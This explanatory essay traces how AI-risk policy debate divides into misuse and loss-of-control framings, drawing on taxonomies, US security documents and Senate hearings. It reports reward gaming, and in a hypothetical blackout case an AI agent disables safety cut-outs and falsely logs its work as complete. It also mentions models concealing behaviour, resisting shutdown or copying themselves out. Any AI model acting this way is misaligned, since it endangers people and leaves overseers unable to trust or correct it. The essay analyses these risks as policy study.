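# How policy debate came to treat AI danger as a question of who controls AI

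## What is the difference between asking who controls AI and asking whether it can be controlled?

Governments, companies and researchers describe the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. The first is that terrorists, criminals, hostile states or would-be autocrats may get hold of a powerful system and use it to do harm. The second is that the system itself may act in ways that nobody chose and nobody can stop. Both ideas are about as old as the computer. Since 2016, as governments have begun to write AI policy, both have appeared throughout strategy papers, hearings, laws and news reports, especially in the United States and Britain.

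In the wielder-centric framing, the danger of AI depends on who holds the technology and what they intend to do with it, while in the system-centric framing it depends on whether people can control the AI system itself. These are analysts' labels, which officials and executives seldom use. They talk instead about "bad actors", "adversaries", "rogue AI", "safety" and "security", and a word like "safety" can fit either framing.

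A framing emphasises one part of a problem as the cause, which makes one kind of remedy look natural. It doesn't capture everything the speaker believes, and a senator who asks about bioterrorism may later ask about runaway machines. The claim that people are the danger can be a reassurance about machines or a warning in its own right, and some speakers combine it with a fear of the machines themselves. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) gives some idea of how these positions mix. It used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme. Eight speakers argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who direct them. The paper classes this argument as optimistic about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable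 catastrophe. Seven speakers also focused on people but were pessimistic, arguing that a few states or companies will hold the most powerful AI and use it to subjugate everyone else. Ten argued that self-improving systems may either escape their safeguards or fall into the wrong hands before anyone has made them safe.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with an AI system. For some years analysts paired it with accidents, meaning harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called this pairing the prevailing approach in the field. It gave faked video for political disruption and drones that recognise their own targets as examples of misuse, and a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings as an example of an accident.

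They thought the pairing left something out. Both halves concern the last step in a chain of causes, and both rest on the assumption that one agent could have prevented the harm by acting differently. A malicious user could have had other motives or less access, and an engineer could have been more patient, competent or cautious. Sometimes, though, changing one agent would barely change the risk. Structural risk is the risk of this kind of harm, which comes from conditions AI creates, such as competition between states, and has no single culprit or fault behind it.

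Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the point with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would different incentives, which is why the structural view points policymakers towards regulation, liability and agreements that bind all competitors at once.

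Later schemes have more categories but keep roughly the same three parts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sets out Google DeepMind's thinking. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has the broadest backing of these, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

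| Scheme | Cause lies with people | Cause lies with the system or its makers' errors | Cause lies in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs; organizational risks | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks |

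These categories fit the two questions only roughly. "Organizational risks", for instance, include the theft of a model from a careless company, which requires a thief as well as an error. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. They sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a bad human differ a good deal from defences against a bad AI. Their definition of misuse is also narrower than the wielder-centric framing, because it requires a user who acts against the developer's wishes. It excludes a government that builds its own model to spy on its citizens, though many people fear exactly that kind of wielder.

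### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Engineers train modern AI models on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this training can go wrong. First, the goal may be a poor stand-in for what people wanted. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game and rewarded for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race, but collected the maximum score by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson even when the goal is sound. Researchers trained another agent to fetch a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the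 old place.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. This goes much further than what happened with the boat and the coin, which put nobody in danger. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things. The systems would have to be able to undermine control, for example by hiding their behaviour from overseers and carrying out long plans. They would have to be inclined to use those abilities that way. And people would have to deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage.

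Misalignment is the usual explanation for an AI system's propensity to escape oversight, but it is not the same as loss of control. If engineers can switch off a misaligned model, they have not lost control of it. Misuse could also cause loss of control, if a person deliberately directed a system to escape oversight, whether from malice or from a belief that humans ought to have less power over AI.

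Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they have come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions. This can happen even if the system never resists control, and there is no sharp line between it and structural risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also distinguishes loss of control by pace, separating a quick, open takeover from a slow build-up of weaknesses that leads to loss of control once something triggers it.

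Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues cite some who consider human extinction plausible and others who think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the scenarios weakly plausible based on evidence from current systems. It added that such findings do not refute the theory, since the relevant behaviour may appear only at untested levels of capability. It also recommended that governments analyse misuse and control risks separately.

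In the usual sense, loss of control means that an AI system is outside anyone's control. If a dictator's AI systems obey every order, the population has lost control of its own life, but this isn't loss of control in the usual sense because the dictator controls the systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which always depends on who has it and at what level. On their definition, the dictator's subjects have lost control because of AI, so who controls a system and whether anyone does become two cases of one problem. This broader definition may be philosophically better, but most policy documents use the narrower sense, which places the dictator in the wielder-centric framing.

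### The system-centric idea from Wiener to 2023

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried both about who would control machines and about whether machines could be controlled. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he discussed a governing machine that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had imagined in *Le Monde*. Wiener thought the machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take over. Its "real danger" was that some people might use it to increase their control over the rest of the human race. A few pages later in the same chapter, he compared a machine that learns to a genie from a bottle, which is under no obligation to decide as its owner would have decided.

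By 1960, programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took this as proof that their makers no longer had complete control of them. His argument is mostly about speed. People may in principle be able to understand a machine's every step, but that understanding is useless if it comes after the machine has finished, just as a driver's reactions are useless once the car has hit the wall. Wiener also described misalignment decades before the word came into use. If engineers train a machine for push-button war on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

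Wiener still feared tyrants in 1960, but he had come to think machines were more capable. His earlier confidence had depended on his belief that machines were weak, and someone who thinks AI is weak will naturally worry first about who owns it.

Bengio and colleagues list Wiener with Alan Turing and I. J. Good as founding figures of computing who raised the concern. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would design still better ones and soon leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever its makers intended. Hadshar lays out the later form of the argument in four steps, none of which requires anyone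 to intend harm: some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of those develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of these seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity ends up permanently disempowered. Reviewing the evidence in 2023, Hadshar found many real examples of systems that exploit badly specified goals but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

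In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement brought an idea from a fairly small literature into general politics, but its wording did not clearly adopt the system-centric framing. It names AI as the source of the risk without specifying whether people would use AI to cause extinction or AI would do so on its own. The Center's own researchers were concerned about both. Hendrycks and colleagues list four dangers in their overview, beginning with malicious use, which they introduce with the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and ending with rogue AIs.

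### One blackout, three stories

A hypothetical case shows why the choice between these questions matters. A large city loses power for a week in winter, and people die. In every version of the case, the immediate cause is that an AI model exploited flaws in the software that runs the power grid.

Suppose first that terrorists asked the AI for help. They opened an account with its developer, disguised their purpose and got working instructions. The blame falls first on the terrorists and then on the company that served them. The remedies are those Shah and colleagues list against misuse. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, limit dangerous abilities to vetted customers, and test in advance how much uplift a model gives, meaning how much it increases someone's ability to do harm.

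Now suppose that a hostile state's spies had stolen the model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. They altered it so that it no longer refused requests, and ran it on their own computers. Banning accounts would not help, because the attacker has no account. People would blame the foreign state and the company's weak security. The remedy would be to give fewer staff access to the weights, harden the systems and perhaps keep more of the work secret. This scenario also best fits the race argument, the claim that a country must build advanced AI before a rival does because the rival would use it badly.

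In the last version of the story, the grid company itself runs the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and tells it to keep maintenance on schedule. Safety cut-outs keep interrupting the work, so the model uses the software flaws to disable them and logs the job as complete. The grid then fails. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake if the model had no information that it would cause harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly, in their broad sense of the word, acted against its developer's intent. Nobody attacked the grid, and although some people are still to blame, such as the managers who gave the agent so much access, they all meant well. The user was a vetted, law-abiding national company. So the remedy has to act on the AI system. Developers can improve its training and oversight, monitor it as a security team would monitor an untrusted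 insider, and restrict its permissions. Operators can keep it away from the grid until somebody can show that it is safe there.

If the grid company had also rushed the agent into service because its competitors already had one, the last story would be structural too, much like Uber's. Some remedies help in all three cases. Patching the grid's software, for example, makes it safer against terrorists, spies and stray agents. Other remedies reduce one risk but increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a system with less agency carries less risk from misalignment but more from misuse, because it does nothing to block a bad order. Similarly, if a system accepts correction from outside, whoever holds it can repurpose it.

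### How to sort a policy statement

A reader can classify most documents and speeches by what the speaker names as the source of the harm and what the proposed remedy acts on. If both are people (users, thieves, rivals or owners), the statement is wielder-centric. A clear example is a minister who warns of terrorists and proposes to vet customers. If both are the system, as in a bill that cites deceptive models and requires developers to prove that they can shut them down, the statement is system-centric. If the speaker blames competition and wants rules that bind all competitors, it is structural. If the source and the remedy fall into different categories, the statement is mixed.

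Vocabulary can mislead because the same terms are used for both questions. "Control" can refer to a government's control of a technology or an engineer's control of a machine. "Systemic risk" is even more confusing. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI on work and human autonomy, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. A promise to "test advanced models" is also ambiguous until we know what the tests look for. Even then, the same test score may be relevant to both questions. For example, a system's skill at breaking into computers matters because a criminal could use it and because the system could use it to resist shutdown.

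The 2023 extinction statement can't be sorted by this rule because it offers no remedy beyond mitigation. Other texts plainly name both dangers. The British government's plans for its November 2023 AI Safety Summit, as quoted by Hadshar, covered "misuse risks" and "loss of control risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, as dividing the harms that people fear into "loss of control" and "misuse".

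### What would count as displacement

A claim that one framing displaced the other needs a starting point, and 2019 is a useful one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found misuse and accidents paired that year, and the typical accident was a car crash or a failure in an energy system. This complicates any simple story of decline, because if fear of uncontrollable AI was ever the default in policy, it became so later.

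Three tests can show whether the system-centric framing then lost ground. The first is whether it received less attention, measured by its share of speeches, questions, reports and articles about AI danger. The share matters because when everyone is talking more about AI, both framings can grow in absolute terms while one shrinks relative to the other.

Another test is to look only at texts that mention both dangers and see which one they treat as the default. The British summit plans put misuse first, and NAVER's framework puts loss of control first. Order alone is weak evidence, since one of the two has to come first. It is stronger evidence if one danger regularly gets worked examples and deadlines while the other gets a subordinate clause or is called "speculative".

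The hardest test to apply, and probably the most important, is whether the share of budgets, staff and legal duties directed at the system itself has fallen. What a government says is weaker evidence, because it could stop mentioning loss of control while still paying for research into it, or mention it constantly and fund nothing. But public accounts seldom separate work on misuse from work on loss of control. A single budget line for "model evaluation" may pay for both a study of whether novices can make a pathogen and a study of whether a model hides its abilities from examiners, and only a breakdown by project would show how much went to each.

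## What danger did national security bodies see in AI?

In 2016 *WIRED* published an interview with Barack Obama, then in his last year as US president. One interviewer, Scott Dadich, asked about the fear, which he associated with Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. Obama began with narrow systems, reasoning that if a computer could play Go, an algorithm to maximise profits on the stock exchange was probably within sight. The first person or organisation to develop one could bring down the market. A self-teaching program whose only job was to penetrate the nuclear codes would also be a problem. He summed up his directive to his national security team as "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". They should worry about hostile states and groups breaking into systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity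 work. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reproduced the exchange.

Obama postponed the system-centric question rather than dismissing it. Joi Ito of MIT, who was also interviewing him, said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. Ito thought it would first take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. His ranking therefore depended on the beliefs that very capable systems were some way off and that people would see them coming in time to unplug them. Wiener had reasoned in much the same way in 1954, when he thought machines were too crude to take over.

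In presidents' statements, concern about who wields AI came first, but the armed forces had an older worry about their machines, that they would malfunction. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes how a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three. Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing. But they involved conventional software, whose rules engineers can trace, and the remedy was to make it more reliable, which didn't require supposing that it would resist correction.

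### The commission and the chip controls

In 2018 Congress created a commission of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals to advise it and the president on AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that "AI systems will also be used in the pursuit of power." They expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into "smart weapons". They also described China as an AI peer in many areas and said it aimed to take the lead within a decade.

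As remedies, they asked for $40 billion for research, perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories, an academy to train technologists for government and a new council at the White House. They also wanted more AI, because they thought the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without "ubiquitous AI capabilities". The letter clearly treats the danger as a matter of who wields AI. Using more AI for defense also makes sense only if the systems reliably do what their owners want.

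The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence considered whether AI systems could be relied on. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and another called "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems". Still, observers at the time saw the commission's project mainly as part of a contest between states. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described it as a drive to secure American leadership in a struggle with rivals, presumably China and Russia, to weaponise AI.

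Competition with China over AI led the United States to restrict chip exports. Schmidt and Work had pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country had to keep as large a lead as possible. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified the rules by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its use of computing for surveillance and human rights abuses.

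An export control of this kind treats the same chip as harmless in Texas and dangerous in Shenzhen. It applies whether or not anyone can control the AI that runs on the chip. Limiting computing power in China might also delay an uncontrollable system there, but that wasn't the stated purpose, and the control did nothing to slow development in the United States.

### Control enters the documents

Loss of control had a much larger place in a report published in early 2024. The State Department had commissioned it from Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy. Gladstone presented "weaponization" and "loss of control" as two dangers side by side and proposed remedies for both. It recommended tighter control of chips and better security at the laboratories, but also legal limits on the computing power that developers could use to train a model. Under the rule in the previous section, the report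 counts as mixed. The department did not adopt its recommendations as policy.

Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 followed from his Executive Order 14110 of the year before and bound federal agencies. Most of it concerned American leadership in AI and the government's use of it. Biden told agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American developers from foreign spies. He also directed the US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models that companies volunteered. The list of dangers put help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons first, followed by a model's ability to behave maliciously on its own and to automate the development of other dangerous models. The memorandum therefore also covered both danger from people and danger from AI itself, but it gave much more space to rivals and misuse.

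A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. This is almost purely a race argument, in which the danger is that China builds AGI first and the remedy is for the United States to build it sooner. The recommendation rests on the assumption that the system would obey its builders, because building it sooner would be a poor way to protect the country if it might not.

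President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was also mostly about winning a race. It treated the national security risks of frontier models mainly as matters of cyberattacks and weapons. But it also recommended that the government invest in breakthroughs in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness. According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. The plan thus treated the system-centric problem as an obstacle that research could remove so that AI could be used more.

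The National Security Strategy of December 2025 grouped AI with biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. The following month, the Defense Department's strategy, as quoted by CNAS, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The latest Annual Threat Assessment (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026), published in March 2026, says it is essential to ensure that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used", which covers both framings. It returns to control of the machines only once, warning that military and intelligence uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy". The rest of the passage on AI concerns American leadership, the supply of chips and China's talent, data and funding, so the wielder-centric framing gets far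 more detail.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director, was more explicit before the Senate Intelligence Committee that month. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She presented this as the intelligence agencies' view rather than her own. She gave no example of such a machine, but she did give one of misuse, in which hackers used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services and religious institutions.

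The assessment also gave less space than earlier editions to some of the ways people and governments might misuse AI. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2024 edition warned that authoritarian governments might use AI for fake content, mass surveillance and repression beyond their borders. The 2026 edition gave AI far more prominence but contained nothing meaningful about disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy. Some concerns about misuse therefore received less attention while loss of control gained a sentence, but more attention to one framing does not have to mean less for the other.

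In September 2026, the journalist Ken Klippenstein argued in his newsletter piece *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that the spy agencies think AI simply magnifies existing threats. He contrasted their view with what he considered hysteria in the press. Most of the threat assessment fits his description, though Gabbard's sentence about autonomous machines does not. The House Intelligence Committee was more alarmed, warning in a report at the start of that month that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster akin to 9/11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

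### Counting the language of threat

In international relations, the theory of securitization, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in 1998, explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. A speaker with authority persuades an audience that there is a threat to the survival of something it values, and so gains permission for exceptional measures. Securitization depends on whether the audience accepts the threat, not on whether the threat is real. Wæver had already warned that states may exploit the process to expand their own power. Scholars call it macrosecuritization when the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole rather than a nation.

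Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the United States. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning documents, statements and articles by people or bodies with the standing to shape debate. These came from government, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press, represented by CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", taking the first codes from the theory and adding more after a first round of reading.

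"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 appearances, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255. They also counted how often pairs of codes occurred together:

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
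| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

The code "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". The code that most often accompanied "catastrophic" was "control", although "security" was twice as common overall. "Control" might refer to arms control or export controls as well as to control of an AI system, and the published counts do not separate these meanings. They therefore do not establish that there were two separate conversations, one about enemies and the other about uncontrollable machines.

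Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two main logics in government texts. In the threat-based logic, the speaker identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. In the risk-based logic, which often has no clear enemy, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, safety margins and continuing regulation. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither logic and treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics, in which governments trade one good against another.

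Their clearest contrast is between the 2019 interim report of Schmidt and Work's commission and Biden's 2023 executive order. In the commission's report, "militarization" accounted for 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" for 3.34%. In the order, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. The share for "militarization" was even higher, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators.

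These two logics don't match the two framings exactly. A threat-based text with a named enemy is almost always wielder-centric, but a risk-based text could be about misuse, misalignment or both. For example, the passage that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote from the executive order mentions biotechnology and cybersecurity as well as AI's "opacity and complexity". Their results support the claim that security bodies wrote mostly about adversaries, but are much weaker evidence about how many other officials feared that AI itself might be uncontrollable.

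Outside government, people who warned about AI usually wanted to protect all of humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued statements at Oxford, Beijing and Venice that called for international governance of catastrophic risks. But *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, presented China as a rival from which the free world needed protection. Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda, also focused on the Chinese Communist Party.

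Government texts may have differed so much because bodies write according to their mandates, with a national security commission looking for enemies and the White House for rules. The differences may also reflect which administration was in office. Most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term, and the risk-based approach was more common under Biden. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence for this second explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government leaned towards the risk-based approach. There are too few documents to separate the two explanations statistically.

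The study has other limits. The researchers chose the texts rather than drawing them at random, and used two outlets to represent the whole press. They coded the commission's interim report, not the final report of 2021. All the texts predate Trump's second term, so the study cannot test whether the pattern held under the Action Plan. The article reports no check on whether a second coder would have labelled the passages the same way. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study and, as its name indicates, has an interest in the subject.

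Their discussion of consequences is more useful than the counts for judging whether securitization crowds out work on loss of control. They don't think it has to. If Washington forces companies to guard their model weights against China, it also makes theft harder for terrorists and may slow the spread of systems that nobody can control. They compare this with the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was meant to limit their spread to adversaries and made the whole world safer. But securitization can lead states to militarise AI, spend more on the race and take less care. In an extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it gaining an unbeatable lead. They think the most important factor is whether officials are more afraid of the dangers of AI or of losing to a rival.

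### Dissent within the security field

Many people who work in national security fear both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a 70-question survey of current and former security professionals, including retired generals and admirals and former under secretaries. Nearly half had served in the Defense Department or still did, according to DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (2026).

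Respondents ranked misuse by adversaries, such as to create biological or cyber weapons, first among threats to the country, and 72% placed it in their top three. Yet 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain that control. 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. And 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to keep the American lead. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's view, eight months earlier, that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

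Respondents with particular expertise answered further questions. Of the 42 who took the cybersecurity part, 93% favoured mandatory regulation. Another 42 specialists answered questions about nuclear weapons. Their leading worries were erroneous or ambiguous advice from AI and the tendency of people under time pressure to trust a machine too readily, each of which 62% placed in their top three. Both worries have more to do with the system and its users than with enemies, but neither involves an AI that resists control.

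The release does not give the total number of respondents or explain how the institute recruited them, so the percentages may not represent the profession. Most of the subgroups are small, and the one on chemical and biological weapons had only 25 members. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the work. But the figures may understate current concern. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, pointed out that respondents had answered before a recent run of cybersecurity incidents in which people lost control of frontier models, and was sure the incidents would have affected their answers.

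CNAS uses military terms to argue that misalignment should be taken seriously. It distinguishes misalignment from the ordinary unreliability of the Patriot because the usual fixes may fail. Greater capability normally improves an unreliable system, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets only gets better at finding them. Testing may not reveal the fault, since a system with the wrong goal can behave correctly until conditions change. A misaligned system can also keep working towards the wrong goal and even counteract attempts to correct it, whereas an unreliable one makes scattered errors that it may later correct.

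They think war makes all this more likely. Battle creates situations that no one trained the model for, and adversaries will try to create more of them. Developers usually train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas the armed forces need systems that keep secrets, deceive the enemy and help apply force, but only with authorisation. Teaching a model when deception is allowed is harder than teaching it never to deceive. The authors worry most about models with strong hacking skills, which might copy themselves to outside computers, and about models that help build their successors and could pass on their faults.

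The paper recommends that agencies run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards catch it. It also recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one hidden flaw does not affect every system, and that the government fund alignment research that companies neglect. It does not ask the Pentagon to leave the AI race, and argues that the decisive advantage will go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on". This argument makes alignment more appealing to a defence department, but gives it no reason to stop if alignment proves too slow. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, supported the paper.

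In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raised a different kind of objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk have both weakened the standards that military technology has to meet.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the formal analysis of risk. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the everyday risks that people accept. Engineers can turn limits like this into requirements for particular equipment. At the strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers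 West list, a safety function may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. The United States kept to this approach during the nuclear arms race, and Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to abandon it for a supposed AI race with China.

AI has no agreed limits of this kind, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies and AI safety groups have filled the gap with their own. Their example is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI developers have borrowed the term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without attaching a number or specifying a use. An officer who has to approve a system may see the term and assume that the system meets the engineering standard. The armed forces could then field a tool that fails unpredictably and gives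 enemies new ways to attack, so the hurry to beat China would leave the country weaker.

Khlaaf and Myers West treat fears of autonomous AI as speculative, and the incidents that Tkeshelashvili mentions have made that part of their paper look dated. Their point about thresholds doesn't depend on it, because a commander needs to know how often a system will fail in a given job, whether the cause is misalignment or a bug. If a model can behave well in tests and badly in the field, traditional testing won't produce a trustworthy failure rate. CNAS responds to this problem by calling for new tests and safeguards around the model, whereas by Khlaaf and Myers West's standard, a system that cannot demonstrate an acceptable failure rate is not ready for military use.

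## What did legislators hear and ask about between 2023 and the summer of 2026?

Unlike national security bodies, which have a mandate to look for adversaries, legislators can ask about whatever worries them or their voters. In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Within three months, witnesses had told the subcommittee about both the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. The senators spent much of their time on more familiar issues, such as elections, jobs and copyright.

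### The first hearing, May 2023

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording of his voice that software had cloned from his Senate speeches, speaking words written by ChatGPT. He asked what would have happened if the program had endorsed Vladimir Putin. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then listed harms that had already appeared, including disinformation, fraud and housing discrimination, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. Hawley asked whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread power among ordinary people, or the atom bomb.

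The three witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM called AI "just a tool" and wanted rules for particular uses rather than for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, described current systems as "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control" and said even their makers did not entirely understand them. He also warned about people misusing AI, including outsiders who would sway elections and criminals who would create "counterfeit people".

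One exchange shows how a question about control could turn into one about jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The sentence comes from a 2015 blog post in which Altman worried that machines might wipe people out through indifference. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal said, and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and added that people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and one they had a great deal of control over. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, but he gave no example.

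Most of the other senators asked about the use of AI on their constituents. Hawley cited research in which a language model predicted people's answers to opinion surveys, and asked what campaigns or foreign governments might do with such predictions. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks when a program imitated his songs. Several senators brought up Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, because they thought Congress had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat that mistake.

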